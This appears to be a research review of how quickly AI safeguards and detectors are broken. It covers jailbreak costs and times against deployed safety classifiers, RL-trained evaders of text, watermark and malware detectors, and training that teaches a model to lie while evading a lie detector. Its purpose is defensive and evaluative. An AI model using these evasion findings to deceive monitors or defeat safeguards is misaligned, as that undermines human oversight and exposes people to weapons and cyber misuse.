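Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that training on a model's written reasoning or internals makes them much less useful for monitoring. In the lie-detector study, for example, the GRPO model that lied 93% of the time kept nearly all its answers below the detector's threshold, so a developer looking only at the flags couldn't have told it apart from an honest model. Many of the lies still scored higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught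 some of them but also caused more false alarms.

Supporters of using detectors in training reply that leaving the detector out doesn't remove the incentive to lie. In the lie-detector study, labelers without a detector would prefer the lie 73% of the time. A probe can also supply information that is otherwise expensive to get. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) to correct or retract false claims, using probes as part of the reward. Over 300 training steps, the probe-based rewards cost about $3,800 to compute, compared with an estimated $344,000 to get rewards from a stronger model with web search.

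The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the model initially making fewer false claims, and the rest came from corrections the probes triggered while it was answering. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. The researchers ran the reward probes on an unchanged copy of the original model, so changes in the trained model's activations couldn't affect the reward. After training, the probes chose good corrections about as well on the trained model as on the original.

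Prasad and colleagues caution that further training might change this. Their evaluation also used the same system that labeled the probes' training data, so the evaluation could share some of the probes' errors.

These results are evidence against a blanket ban on training with detectors, but developers still need an independent check. Cundy and Gleave knew which answers were lies because they could compare them with the background facts. The case for using a detector in training is strongest when a developer can likewise verify at least a sample of answers.

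The usual compromise, which Cundy and Gleave also recommend, is to train on some detectors and keep others out of training for later checks. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, new linear probes fitted after the honesty training had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, almost the same as on the original model. This suggests the model's activations still distinguished honest from dishonest text. But the test used labeled examples from an existing dataset, so it doesn't directly show how well a probe would catch the trained model's own remaining lies.

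A detector can lose accuracy even if it is kept out of training. In one set of runs by Wong and colleagues, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and three judges not used in training lost 30% to 34%. All four were language models with the same instructions. A detector that works differently, or a person who checks the facts, would probably provide a more independent test.

A developer can also defeat a detector that was kept out of training by using it to decide which model to keep, which is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. Suppose the detector catches a dishonest model 80% of the time, and the developer retrains whenever it flags one. If every attempt produces a dishonest model and the results are independent, the chance that one passes within five attempts is 67%.

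### What developers' policies cover

The clearest published policy concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* says the company avoids grading this reasoning directly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that penalizing bad thoughts may not stop bad behavior. If the reasoning never affects the reward, training is less likely to teach the model to disguise it. The policy doesn't settle whether to train on probes that read activations, or on a detector that takes only the final answer as input.

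Companies have found the rule hard to follow. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out harder-to-measure effects, and it kept its policy against such grading. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI also publishes monitorability results for its models and has released some of the tests for other developers to use.

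According to Redwood Research, Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6. For the earlier Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid such exposure. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's safety case doesn't rely much on reading the chain of thought.

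It suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward system receives. A sample of that size would almost certainly catch an error that affects 8% of episodes, but would have at most about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error, which affected fewer than 0.01%. An automated test could cover far more episodes by changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the reward changes.

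## How long deployed safety classifiers have held

Companies that sell the most capable models guard them with classifiers that flag requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and answers that provide it. An attacker who wants a lot of such help needs a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many harmful requests. Several organizations have measured how long it takes to find one, or what it costs. Their figures are the closest available substitute for data on time to break for commercial detectors.

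The organizations define "universal" differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looks for answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, requires success on 75% of its test requests in one field, such as chemical weapons. Anthropic requires answers to all eight of its test questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

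### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute measures the difficulty of finding one by the hours its own experts spend. The report's main comparison covers two models released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse.

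| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Type of attack | Already public | New and complex |
| Success rate | 98% | 89% |

Expert time rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to seven hours, but the 10 minutes covered only finding and applying a published attack, while the seven hours included inventing one. The comparison therefore shows mainly that copying a public method no longer worked on the later model. That matters to defenders because far more people can copy an attack than devise one, and the institute expects that a novice would need much longer than its experts did.

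Davies (2025), a member of the institute's jailbreak team, called expert time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month. It depends on who is attacking, and this team had been attacking for two years. It also measures working hours, not how many days a safeguard lasts after release. The testers worked in partnership with the companies, so they presumably didn't face a real attacker's risk of losing their accounts.

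Other comparisons by the institute show how narrow the strong protection was:

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Company, for biological requests | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Topic, for the same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Access to the model | 20 minutes (open weights) | 5 hours (closed weights) |

Companies often build extra classifiers for only one category of misuse, so the other categories lack that protection. Users of open-weight models can switch the classifiers off.

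More capable models weren't much safer. In data from a public contest, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the improvements mainly to companies' investment in defenses. Rankings by F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, show a similar pattern. In July 2026, the latest flagship models averaged roughly 38% to 53% on performance, but their security scores ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. An operator therefore can't assume that a newer model's safeguards will last longer.

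In 2026, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. Six hours is close to the 2025 figure for biological misuse, which suggests that strong protection had spread to another topic, but not that it had become much stronger.

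The AI Security Institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because building a model with any given ability gets cheaper over time. It values safeguards because they delay misuse, which gives governments and companies time to prepare.

### How FAR.AI priced a jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of jailbreaking in dollars. They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. In July 2026, FAR.AI published results for four flagship models in five threat areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

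To save money, the researchers tested the attacks in stages, starting with eight requests per field. Attacks that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to the full set of 72. Three automated graders judged whether each answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough harmful detail.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search | Estimated cost of finding one, by field |
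|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | Over $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where the cost estimates include no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

FAR.AI's headline claim that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300 is based on the average cost per jailbreak, which is the money spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The last column shows the estimated cost for an attacker to find just one. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops the weak ones, tests the rest on about 100 requests and stops at the first reliable one. The estimate also corrects for jailbreaks that are minor variations of one another. By this measure, finding one jailbreak for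 Gemini would cost more than $300 in every field.

Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank the fields differently. For Grok 4.5, cyber was the cheapest field by average cost, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the second method, at $206. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field. The technical report contradicts this. It counts any jailbreak that works in at least one field, and it records none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

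These prices exclude the cost of building the tools and the expert's pay. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. But the expert mostly succeeded against the same models and fields as the random search, with a correlation of 0.93 between their success rates. A developer can therefore use an inexpensive random search to find where an expert is likely to get through.

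### What "held" meant

None of the 1,500 attacks reached 75% success against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any field. In the first stage, both ran at a lower reasoning setting than the other two models, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak, so the setup didn't favor them.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. Timm and colleagues convert this kind of limit into the least an attacker would probably have to spend using their method, assuming a universal jailbreak exists. They give the same figure for Grok 4.5 on biology, so it can't be used to tell which of the unbroken models is strongest.

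The graders probably missed some jailbreaks. When human reviewers checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of the other answers as successes. The reviewers found no jailbreaks in the 100 answers they checked from GPT-5.5 or the 100 from Claude Opus 4.7, which makes it less likely that the graders overlooked many in the strongest models. The test didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

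A more serious limitation is that every attack was fixed in advance. The researchers left out methods that adapt to the target's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much, though they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. This excludes trained attackers and the kind of search Nasr and colleagues used. Results for GPT-5.5 show how much the exclusion can matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, while the institute's researchers found one for cyber requests in six hours. OpenAI's later updates may explain part of the difference.

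For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on Gemini and 49 on GPT. But a safeguard that blocks one attempt will often block similar ones, so the attacker would probably need more. A single success is also far easier to get than a universal jailbreak, so these rates don't show whether Gemini has become more expensive to break reliably.

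A common scale may make such results easier to compare. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed rating a jailbreak's severity by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defenses. Anthropic's main contribution is its Constitutional Classifiers, which it first deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It trains them on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, called a "constitution", about which content is allowed. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer.

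Anthropic had opened this version to the public in February 2025, challenging anyone to get past it on eight questions about chemical weapons. It reported that 339 people took part, sending more than 300,000 messages and spending an estimated 3,700 hours. It took five days for someone to get past it on all eight questions. Four people eventually did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000.

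The five days, unlike the institute's hours, run from a system's opening to its first full break, which is close to the definition of time to break. But the prize money drew hundreds of attackers at once, so the same classifier might last longer in ordinary use. Its owner might also not notice when it failed, because real attackers have no reason to report success.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic built next. Attackers had learned to disguise answers to look harmless to a classifier that checked them without the request. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange classifier", which checks the request and the answer together. This took 50% more compute to run, so the next design used a small classifier to screen everything and sent only the most suspicious 10% or so to a larger one. The final design replaced the small classifier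 with a probe that reads the guarded model's activations.

Anthropic paid people to attack each classifier design. To count as a high-risk break, an attack had to get sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Queries by attackers | High-risk breaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost | Ordinary queries refused |
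|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks for the first design. The one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Neither figure includes time spent by attackers who failed. For the final design, Anthropic estimated that all attackers together spent 1,736 hours. The only high-risk break took 30 hours to find.

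Cunningham and colleagues describe the final design as the most robust, but the evidence for this is thin. It had one high-risk break in 198,000 queries. A design with the previous design's break rate would do at least that well about 48% of the time, and one with the rate of the oldest design in the table would do so about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together provide better evidence of progress, with eight high-risk breaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest design's rate.

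The last two rows show no universal jailbreaks, but experts working outside the paid program did find some for the two-classifier cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated search with no access to the system's internals had also got past Constitutional Classifiers.

### What the protection costs ordinary users

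Anthropic measured the final design's refusal rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The design flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Some of these may have been real attempts to get dangerous information, so it wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of all queries.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system. The table suggests a smaller improvement, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and two newer designs refused less than the final one. The final design's clear advantage is that it needs less compute. The original system added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If the older design in the table added a similar amount, the final one adds less than 1%.

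This is a much better trade-off between security and usefulness than the academic filters offered. PIGuard, the filter that best resisted search attacks in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, roughly halved the share of ordinary tasks an agent completed. The two results come from different kinds of attack and different workloads, but a refusal rate of one in 2,000 is low enough for a company to leave the classifier on for everyone.

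The probe needs little computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. For a 27-billion-parameter model, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they catch more attacks together than either does alone. In the final design, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and the system then combines both scores.

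Such a probe is also harder to copy than a text detector. It works only on the activations of one model, and Anthropic keeps that model's weights private. An outsider would have to learn from the real system's refusals or train against a surrogate that may behave quite differently.

### What these times imply for a trained attacker

People or automated search produced all these breaks, and none came from an attacker trained with RLHF, DPO or GRPO. The times therefore only help set a rough upper limit on how long such an attacker would need. Training can start from a jailbreak people have already found, so the total time shouldn't be much longer than the human search plus the training. The seven hours for biological misuse and the six for GPT-5.5 suggest a limit of days rather than months, at least for attackers as skilled as the institute's.

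There is no corresponding lower limit. A trained attacker could be much faster than people, or it could never succeed and so have nothing to learn from, as happened when Yin and colleagues trained one directly against GPT-5.6. Anthropic's final design might present the same difficulty, since it had one high-risk break in 198,000 queries. But that count leaves out jailbreaks that worked on only a few questions, and a trained attacker could still learn from those.

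FAR.AI's $14,200 isn't a lower limit for training either, because it applies only to attacks that don't learn from the target.

Developers can also run far larger automated attacks than most outsiders. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's safety documentation for that model family, reports more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years of work for a single chip. An outsider with a few thousand dollars would probably find little by repeating the same kind of search, but might still succeed with a method OpenAI hadn't tried. OpenAI continues the search after release and retests its fixes for reported jailbreaks, so an attacker may have only a limited time to use a jailbreak.

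## What the cases needed in compute, data and access

OpenAI's GPT-Red used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a production model. A small team or one person could have trained any of the other evaders with published costs. The table compares the main cases. Its last row, an attack on a deployed Microsoft security product, comes from Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time*. Thresholds and test material differ, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. Percentages are miss rates unless marked otherwise.

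| Case | Detector and access | Method and model size | Data, queries and compute | Result on the target | Detectors left out of training | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicks and colleagues | Originality (text); scores | DPO, 7 billion | Up to 20,000 queries; a few hundred dollars | AUROC 0.99 to 0.62 | RoBERTa-large: AUROC 0.84 to 0.64; Sapling: no change | 61% of human judgments favored the original model |
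| *AuthorMist* | Originality (text); scores | GRPO, 3 billion | At least 20,000 scored rewrites; 16 GPU hours; dollars not reported | 0% to 94%, best of eight | 84% to 100% | Rated 3.15 of 5 in a later test; plain paraphrases 3.78 |
| Ranganath and Ramesh | Two free text detectors; scores | GRPO with LoRA, 4 billion | 240,000 rewrites scored by each detector; GPU hours and dollars not reported | 99.8% | 91.1% and 99.8% | Rated 2.51 of 5; plain paraphrases 3.78 |
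| Wang and colleagues | MAGE (text); scores | Variant of GRPO with LoRA, 4 billion | Several scored rewrites per training text | 1% to 73% | 36% to 92% | Small: rated 4.94 of 5 for meaning |
| Tommasel and Rodriguez | Own surrogate (text); unlimited scoring | GRPO, 3 billion | GPU hours not reported | 1.5% to 98.5%, up to ten tries | Sixth and seventh place in a contest | A third shorter, more repetitive |
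| Diaa and colleagues | Four watermarks; published algorithms only | DPO with LoRA, 0.5 to 7 billion | 7,000 preference samples, no queries to the provider; under 7 GPU hours and $10 | At least 96.6% | At least 94.3% | Small, according to a language model |
| Ye and colleagues | Two image detectors; own copies | GRPO with LoRA, FLUX.1-dev | 230 steps on eight data-center GPUs | Average "real" scores: 41 to 71 and 21 to 38 | Average "real" score: 15 to 32 | None on most measures |
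| PISmith | Meta SecAlign (prompt injection); the model's responses | Modified GRPO, 4 billion | 100 training examples | 87% of single attempts succeeded | 22% to 95% within ten tries, for a version trained on GPT-5.6 Terra | The success rate counts only working attacks |
| Cundy and Gleave | Developer's own lie detector; labels based on its flags | GRPO, 8 billion | Dataset of about 65,000 examples | 93% of answers were lies, nearly all missed | GPT-4o recognized the lies when given the facts | Honesty |
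| Defender case | Microsoft Defender for Endpoint | Reinforcement learning, small open model | About three months' work; $1,500 to $1,600 | Full evasion about 8% of the time | Not reported | Not reported |

The number of detector scores needed varied far more than the model size. Ranganath and Ramesh had their model rewrite each of 10,000 texts eight times and went through the set three times, for a total of 240,000 rewrites. Nicks and colleagues report that most commercial services charge up to $150 per 10,000 queries. At that top price, scoring every rewrite would cost $3,600 per detector. Ranganath and Ramesh avoided this cost by training on free detectors. A query limit therefore hinders GRPO more than DPO, and it doesn't affect someone who practices on a watermark they made themselves.

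### Microsoft Defender for Endpoint

Defender for Endpoint monitors company computers for malicious software. Kyle Avery, a researcher at the security company Outflank, trained Qwen 2.5, an openly available model, to produce malware that the product misses. According to Windows Central, the trained model succeeded about 8% of the time. The rate was 1.1% for DeepSeek's R1, a general model, and less than 1% for Anthropic's Claude.

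The trained model succeeded about seven times as often as R1, but far less often than the text evaders. An 8% success rate would be useless to a student with one essay to submit, but it is more worrying for a company under attack, because a single success may be enough to do damage. Windows Central doesn't give the number of attempts or say how well the model worked after product updates. The comparison models date from 2025, so the gap between the trained model and today's general models could be quite different.

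In a conference talk abstract published as Core Security's *Black Hat Session*, Avery argues that large AI labs neglect specialized tasks, especially those that major providers restrict, and that these tasks suit small teams and independent researchers. The $1,600 training cost supports the claim that such work suits small teams and independent researchers.

### What repeated tries add

If each try had an independent 8% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in eight tries would be 1 − 0.92^8, or about 49%. R1 would need about 60 tries to reach the same probability. Needing fewer tries helps an attacker against a live product, since each try could alert the operator.

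Real tries are not independent. A model's outputs tend to resemble each other, so a product that detects one will often detect the next. Tasks also vary in difficulty. Suppose the model never succeeds on half of its tasks and has a 16% chance per try on the rest. The average is still 8% per try, but at least one of eight tries succeeds on only 38% of tasks. The operator may also block the attacker after the first alert.

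This effect was large for SHADE, the text evader built by Tommasel and Rodriguez. Their LoRA version without a KL penalty evaded the surrogate on 30.3% of prompts with one try and 80.3% with up to ten. If the tries had been independent, ten would have been enough for 97% of prompts, leaving about two of the 66 unsolved instead of 13.

Extra tries add little to an evader that already works. In a small trial by Ranganath and Ramesh, raising the number of rewrites from one to eight increased the average miss rate from 99.7% to 100%. Extra tries also do little for an attacker who can't tell which one worked.

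### Costs that have collapsed

Training runs have become cheap. *AuthorMist* reports training each model in two hours on eight H100 GPUs, which would cost $48 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU hour. The paper warns that computing costs may limit frequent retraining as detectors change. That seems unlikely for anyone selling a rewriting service, though the cost could matter to a student.

Preference data no longer requires paid labelers, because the detector labels it. Diaa and colleagues needed only GPU time to collect their 7,000 samples.

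Attackers also need to know less about the detector. Ranganath and Ramesh could have looked inside the detectors they trained against but used only the scores. Wang and colleagues used the same method against MAGE and RADAR, even though RADAR's developers had trained it to resist paraphrasing.

### Costs that remain

An attacker still has to check that the output does its job, and quick checks can mislead. StealthRL, Ranganath and Ramesh's rewriter, was rewarded in part for staying similar to the original text. Its rewrites averaged 0.90 out of 1 for similarity in the main test but often failed to preserve the meaning. *AuthorMist* reports similarity above 0.94 on a measure of the same kind. When Wang and colleagues tested its model with the stricter BERTScore, it averaged 0.81, below their minimum of 0.85. *AuthorMist* also reports occasional changes of meaning, especially in technical text.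 Malware is harder still because it has to run as well as evade detection.

Reliable detector scores can be difficult to get for training. *AuthorMist* reports rate limits, inconsistent response formats and outages at the commercial services, which limited how much training data could be collected. Free detectors can also be too slow to use in training. Ranganath and Ramesh left out Binoculars and MAGE partly because scoring every rewrite with them would have substantially raised computing costs.

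Labor is probably the largest expense. If a researcher costs $10,000 a month, the three months spent on the Defender project come to $30,000, about 19 times the training cost. The academic studies report at most GPU hours or dollars, and not how long people worked.

Published compute figures also tend to leave out failed runs. The 16 GPU hours in *AuthorMist* cover one training run for one model. Tommasel and Rodriguez tried five strengths of KL penalty. The model collapsed without any penalty, and the two strongest penalties prevented it from learning to evade. Nicks and colleagues trained three models for each detector and kept one. A team that never beats its detector has less to publish, so a typical attempt likely takes more compute than the table shows.

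### The gain over cheaper methods

Several studies tested a cheaper method on the same texts and detectors.

| Test | Cheaper method | Miss rate with the cheaper method | Miss rate with the trained evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPO on MAGE, its training detector | Plain paraphrasing | 3% | 73% |
| DEPO on MAGE | Choosing among four paraphrases by detector score | 9% | 73% |
| DEPO on four other detectors, average | Plain paraphrasing | 55% | 69% |
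| StealthRL on four detectors, average | Plain paraphrasing | 72% | 98% |
| StealthRL on the same four | Swapping in look-alike characters | 97% | 98% |
| AuthorMist on six detectors, average | DIPPER, an older paraphraser | 40% | 95% |
| AuthorMist on the same six | Imitation training without a detector | 65% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 on the Exp watermark | Paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 | 86% | 97% |
| Zheng's DIAL on Chinese text, strong setting | The same system without the detector reward | 92% | 95% |

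Training against a detector helps most when ordinary paraphrasing fails to evade it. Originality missed 3% of DIPPER's paraphrases but 94% of the text from the AuthorMist model trained against it. Winston already missed 99% of DIPPER's paraphrases, so training could add almost nothing. An attacker therefore has the most reason to train against a strong detector, provided its scores are available.

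The character swaps nearly matched StealthRL, but they left the text with a quality rating of 1.97 out of 5, and software can reverse them before a detector scores the text. Their success also depended on the test. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, RADAR at its standard threshold caught almost every altered text from two collections but missed 14% from a third.

Training to evade watermarks may not be worth even $10, since BIRA evades them at least as well without training. Training is easier to justify for long texts, where it more than doubled the success rate in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Pedrotti and colleagues trained without a detector and reduced detectors' performance by an average of 5 percentage points on scientific abstracts and 35 on news.

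Prompting a current general model may be enough to evade some commercial detectors. Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026), in *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, had Gemini rewrite 991 AI-generated answers in the styles of 55 named authors. The average score from QuillBot's detector fell from 67.9% to 11.2%, and 66% of the rewrites scored exactly 0%. For six of the imitated authors, the average stayed above 50%. The researchers didn't test rewrites that didn't imitate a named author, or measure whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. The rewrites were also much longer than the originals, so it isn't clear how much the imitation of style contributed to the drop.

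Buying a rewrite takes even less effort. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that a commercial rewriting service made commercial detectors ineffective, largely by reducing the academic and technical wording that leads them to flag text as AI-written. However, Pangram remained accurate on such rewrites in the audit by Jabarian and Imas.

*UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026) describes a prompt-based approach entered in the same contest as SHADE. According to Tommasel and Rodriguez, translation and small text changes worked better in the previous year's contest than asking a model to imitate a person.

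The text studies compare their evaders only with other software, so they don't show whether training beats editing by hand. The evidence on prompt injection is mixed. People collectively did better than the automated search of Nasr and colleagues but far worse than GPT-Red. GPT-Red had much more computing power than an ordinary attacker, so a small team shouldn't expect a similar advantage.

### Where the cases agree and differ on transfer

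In most cases, evasion works best against the detector used in training and carries over more easily to detectors that work in a similar way. This helps explain the strong transfer between watermarks, which all act on individual tokens. Otherwise, results vary widely. The six AuthorMist models' average miss rates across all the detectors ranged from 32% to 95%, depending on the detector used in training.

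Some disagreements come from the choice of threshold. Ranganath and Ramesh reported that StealthRL transferred well to MAGE, whereas Wang and colleagues found that MAGE missed only 2% of StealthRL's text at the standard threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, MAGE missed 79% of the same text. The standard threshold is looser, so it catches far more of StealthRL's output but must also flag more human writing. An operator who can't accept the extra false positives should expect a miss rate closer to 79%.

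Success against a surrogate can also exaggerate differences between evaders. Two versions of SHADE evaded their surrogate on 98.5% and 80.3% of prompts, but their official contest scores against detectors the team hadn't seen were almost the same, at 0.320 and 0.338.

### Open models, coding agents and labor

Building an evader now takes less work because smaller models suffice among the newer open ones. Diaa and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Tommasel and Rodriguez used Hugging Face's TRL library, while Ranganath and Ramesh trained through a cloud service. A better starting model still improves the result. When Diaa and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, the larger ones wrote better paraphrases at similar miss rates.

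Coding agents can now do much of the remaining programming, such as the error handling and caching that AuthorMist needed for commercial services, and can launch and monitor trial runs. None of these studies measured how much time an agent saves. But if an agent had done half the work on the Defender project, the researcher's half would still have cost $15,000 at the rate assumed above, about ten times the training bill. An agent also can't remove a service's query limit, and someone still has to decide what counts as usable output.

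Reusing an existing evader avoids most of this labor. Diaa and colleagues, Ranganath and Ramesh, and Tommasel and Rodriguez all released trained models, and Wang and colleagues put DEPO online as a demonstration. People who use these models get the results of the successful runs without going through the failed ones. Detector builders can also use them to generate as many evasive texts as they need to test or retrain a detector.

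## Estimating how soon a detector will be broken

Time to break ends when someone can reliably evade the detector. Two later dates may matter more to the owner: when a working tool reaches people who couldn't have built one, and when evasion becomes common in the content the detector screens. A university loses far more when a rewriting service sells students a way to evade its essay detector than when one research group learns to do it. For a classifier that guards against weapons requests, a single capable attacker may be enough, so the first date matters most.

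Nearly all the published evidence concerns the first date, and most of it comes from laboratories. Nicks and colleagues needed less than a day of training to evade OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector. The first version of their study appeared in 2023, four years after OpenAI built the detector, but that gap reflects only when someone published this attack. The second date is easy to observe when researchers release their evaders, as several of the text and watermark teams did. None of those teams measured how much real traffic comes from trained evaders.

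Real attacks can also come before the research version. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*) built what they believe is the first research version of an attack that splits a harmful task across many accounts. Anthropic had already reported real attackers who pursued about thirty targets by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks.

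### Queries, accounts and training time

For an attacker who already has a working training setup, a rough estimate of the first date is

time to break = queries needed / (accounts × daily queries per account) + training time

Nicks and colleagues needed about 10,000 queries for a meaningful effect on RoBERTa-large. If a service allows each account 500 queries a day, an attacker can make that many in 20 days with one account or 4 days with five. Training adds about a day. The table applies the same limit to other cases.

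| What the attacker uses | Queries | One account | Five accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with scores | 10,000 | 21 days | 5 days |
| DPO with flags only, detector misses 30% | 24,000 | 49 days | 11 days |
| DPO with flags only, detector misses 2% | 255,000 | 511 days | 103 days |
| GRPO with scores | 240,000 | 481 days | 97 days |
| A good surrogate, or scores someone has published | 0 | 1 day | 1 day |

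The rows for flags are calculated for an attacker who still needs 5,000 usable pairs, each with one flagged output and one that passes. They overstate the delay for an attacker who trains in rounds, because each round raises the miss rate, which makes the next batch of pairs faster to collect. The GRPO row uses the 240,000 rewrites that Ranganath and Ramesh scored with each of their free detectors.

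The daily limit matters less than how easily an attacker can open accounts. With 100 accounts, even the slowest case in the table takes about six days. An owner should check the last row first, because query limits don't affect it. Training against the free RoBERTa-large detector reduced Originality's performance almost as much as training against Originality itself, and an attacker can train a watermark remover without querying the provider.

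The estimate leaves out preparation, which can take longer than everything else. The project against Microsoft Defender took about three months. The estimate also leaves out the time before anyone wants to attack, which may be years for an obscure detector. The figure of 10,000 queries is based on an old, free detector, so owners should replace it with one obtained by training evaders against their own detector on datasets of several sizes.

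### Reading a test that found no break

Testers sometimes attack a detector for hundreds of hours without breaking it, which limits how often breaks could plausibly occur. If breaks happen at random, at a constant rate of r per hour of effort, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when rT is ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate after T hours without a break is about 3/T per hour.

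If testers attack a detector for 1,000 hours without breaking it, the true rate could still be as high as one break per 333 hours. Ten people working 40 hours a week would reach 1,000 hours in two and a half weeks.

Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier design without finding a universal jailbreak, so the upper limit on the rate of discovery is one per 579 hours. Participants in Anthropic's earlier public challenge spent an estimated 3,700 hours. The same effort against the final design would produce about six universal jailbreaks at the upper limit, but the test is equally consistent with a design that nobody could break.

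The rule also works with queries in place of hours. The same attackers sent 198,000 queries, so the rate could be as high as one universal jailbreak per 66,000 queries. If the testers miss some breaks, the upper limit on the rate rises. FAR.AI's automated graders missed 24% of real jailbreaks. With graders like that, 1,000 hours of testing count as only 760, so the rate could be as high as one break per 253 hours.

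Assuming a constant rate is a more serious weakness, because attackers learn. Attackers spent an average of 27 hours on each universal jailbreak of Anthropic's older design, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. A hundred testers who each stop after ten hours also add up to 1,000 hours, but they would probably find neither kind of jailbreak. An owner should therefore ask how long the most persistent tester worked, as well as the total hours.

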